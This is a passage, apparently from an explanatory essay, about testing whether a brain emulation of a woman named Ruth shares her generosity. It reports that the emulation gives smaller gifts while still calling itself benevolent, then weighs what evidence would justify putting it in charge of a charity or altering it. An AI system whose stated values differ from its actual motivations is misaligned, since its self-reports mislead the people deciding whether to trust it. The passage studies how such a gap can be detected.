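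Researchers then looked for innocent explanations for the smaller gifts. The emulation passed the comprehension quiz and believed that the stranger would receive the money. It pays no rent, which should have made it more generous, so a legitimate change due to its circumstances is unlikely. The most likely explanation is a motivational error that made it less willing to give. It still described itself as benevolent and judged dilemmas as Ruth did, so questionnaires and dilemmas alone would not have revealed the problem.

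The next step depends on which mistake would be worse. If the emulation is to run a charity that Ruth founded, a missed error could seriously harm the charity's beneficiaries, so the trustees should insist on a demonstrated match in giving before they put it in charge. On these results they should refuse. If the builders want to alter the emulation, a false alarm could damage a mind with nothing wrong with it, so they should need both a demonstrated mismatch and the emulation's consent. An undecided result would not justify putting the emulation in charge or altering it.

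The verdict also depends on the margin of change allowed. If Ruth had said before the scan that she would accept a change of up to $7, the same gifts would have counted as a match. She should set the margin rather than the people who build the emulation.
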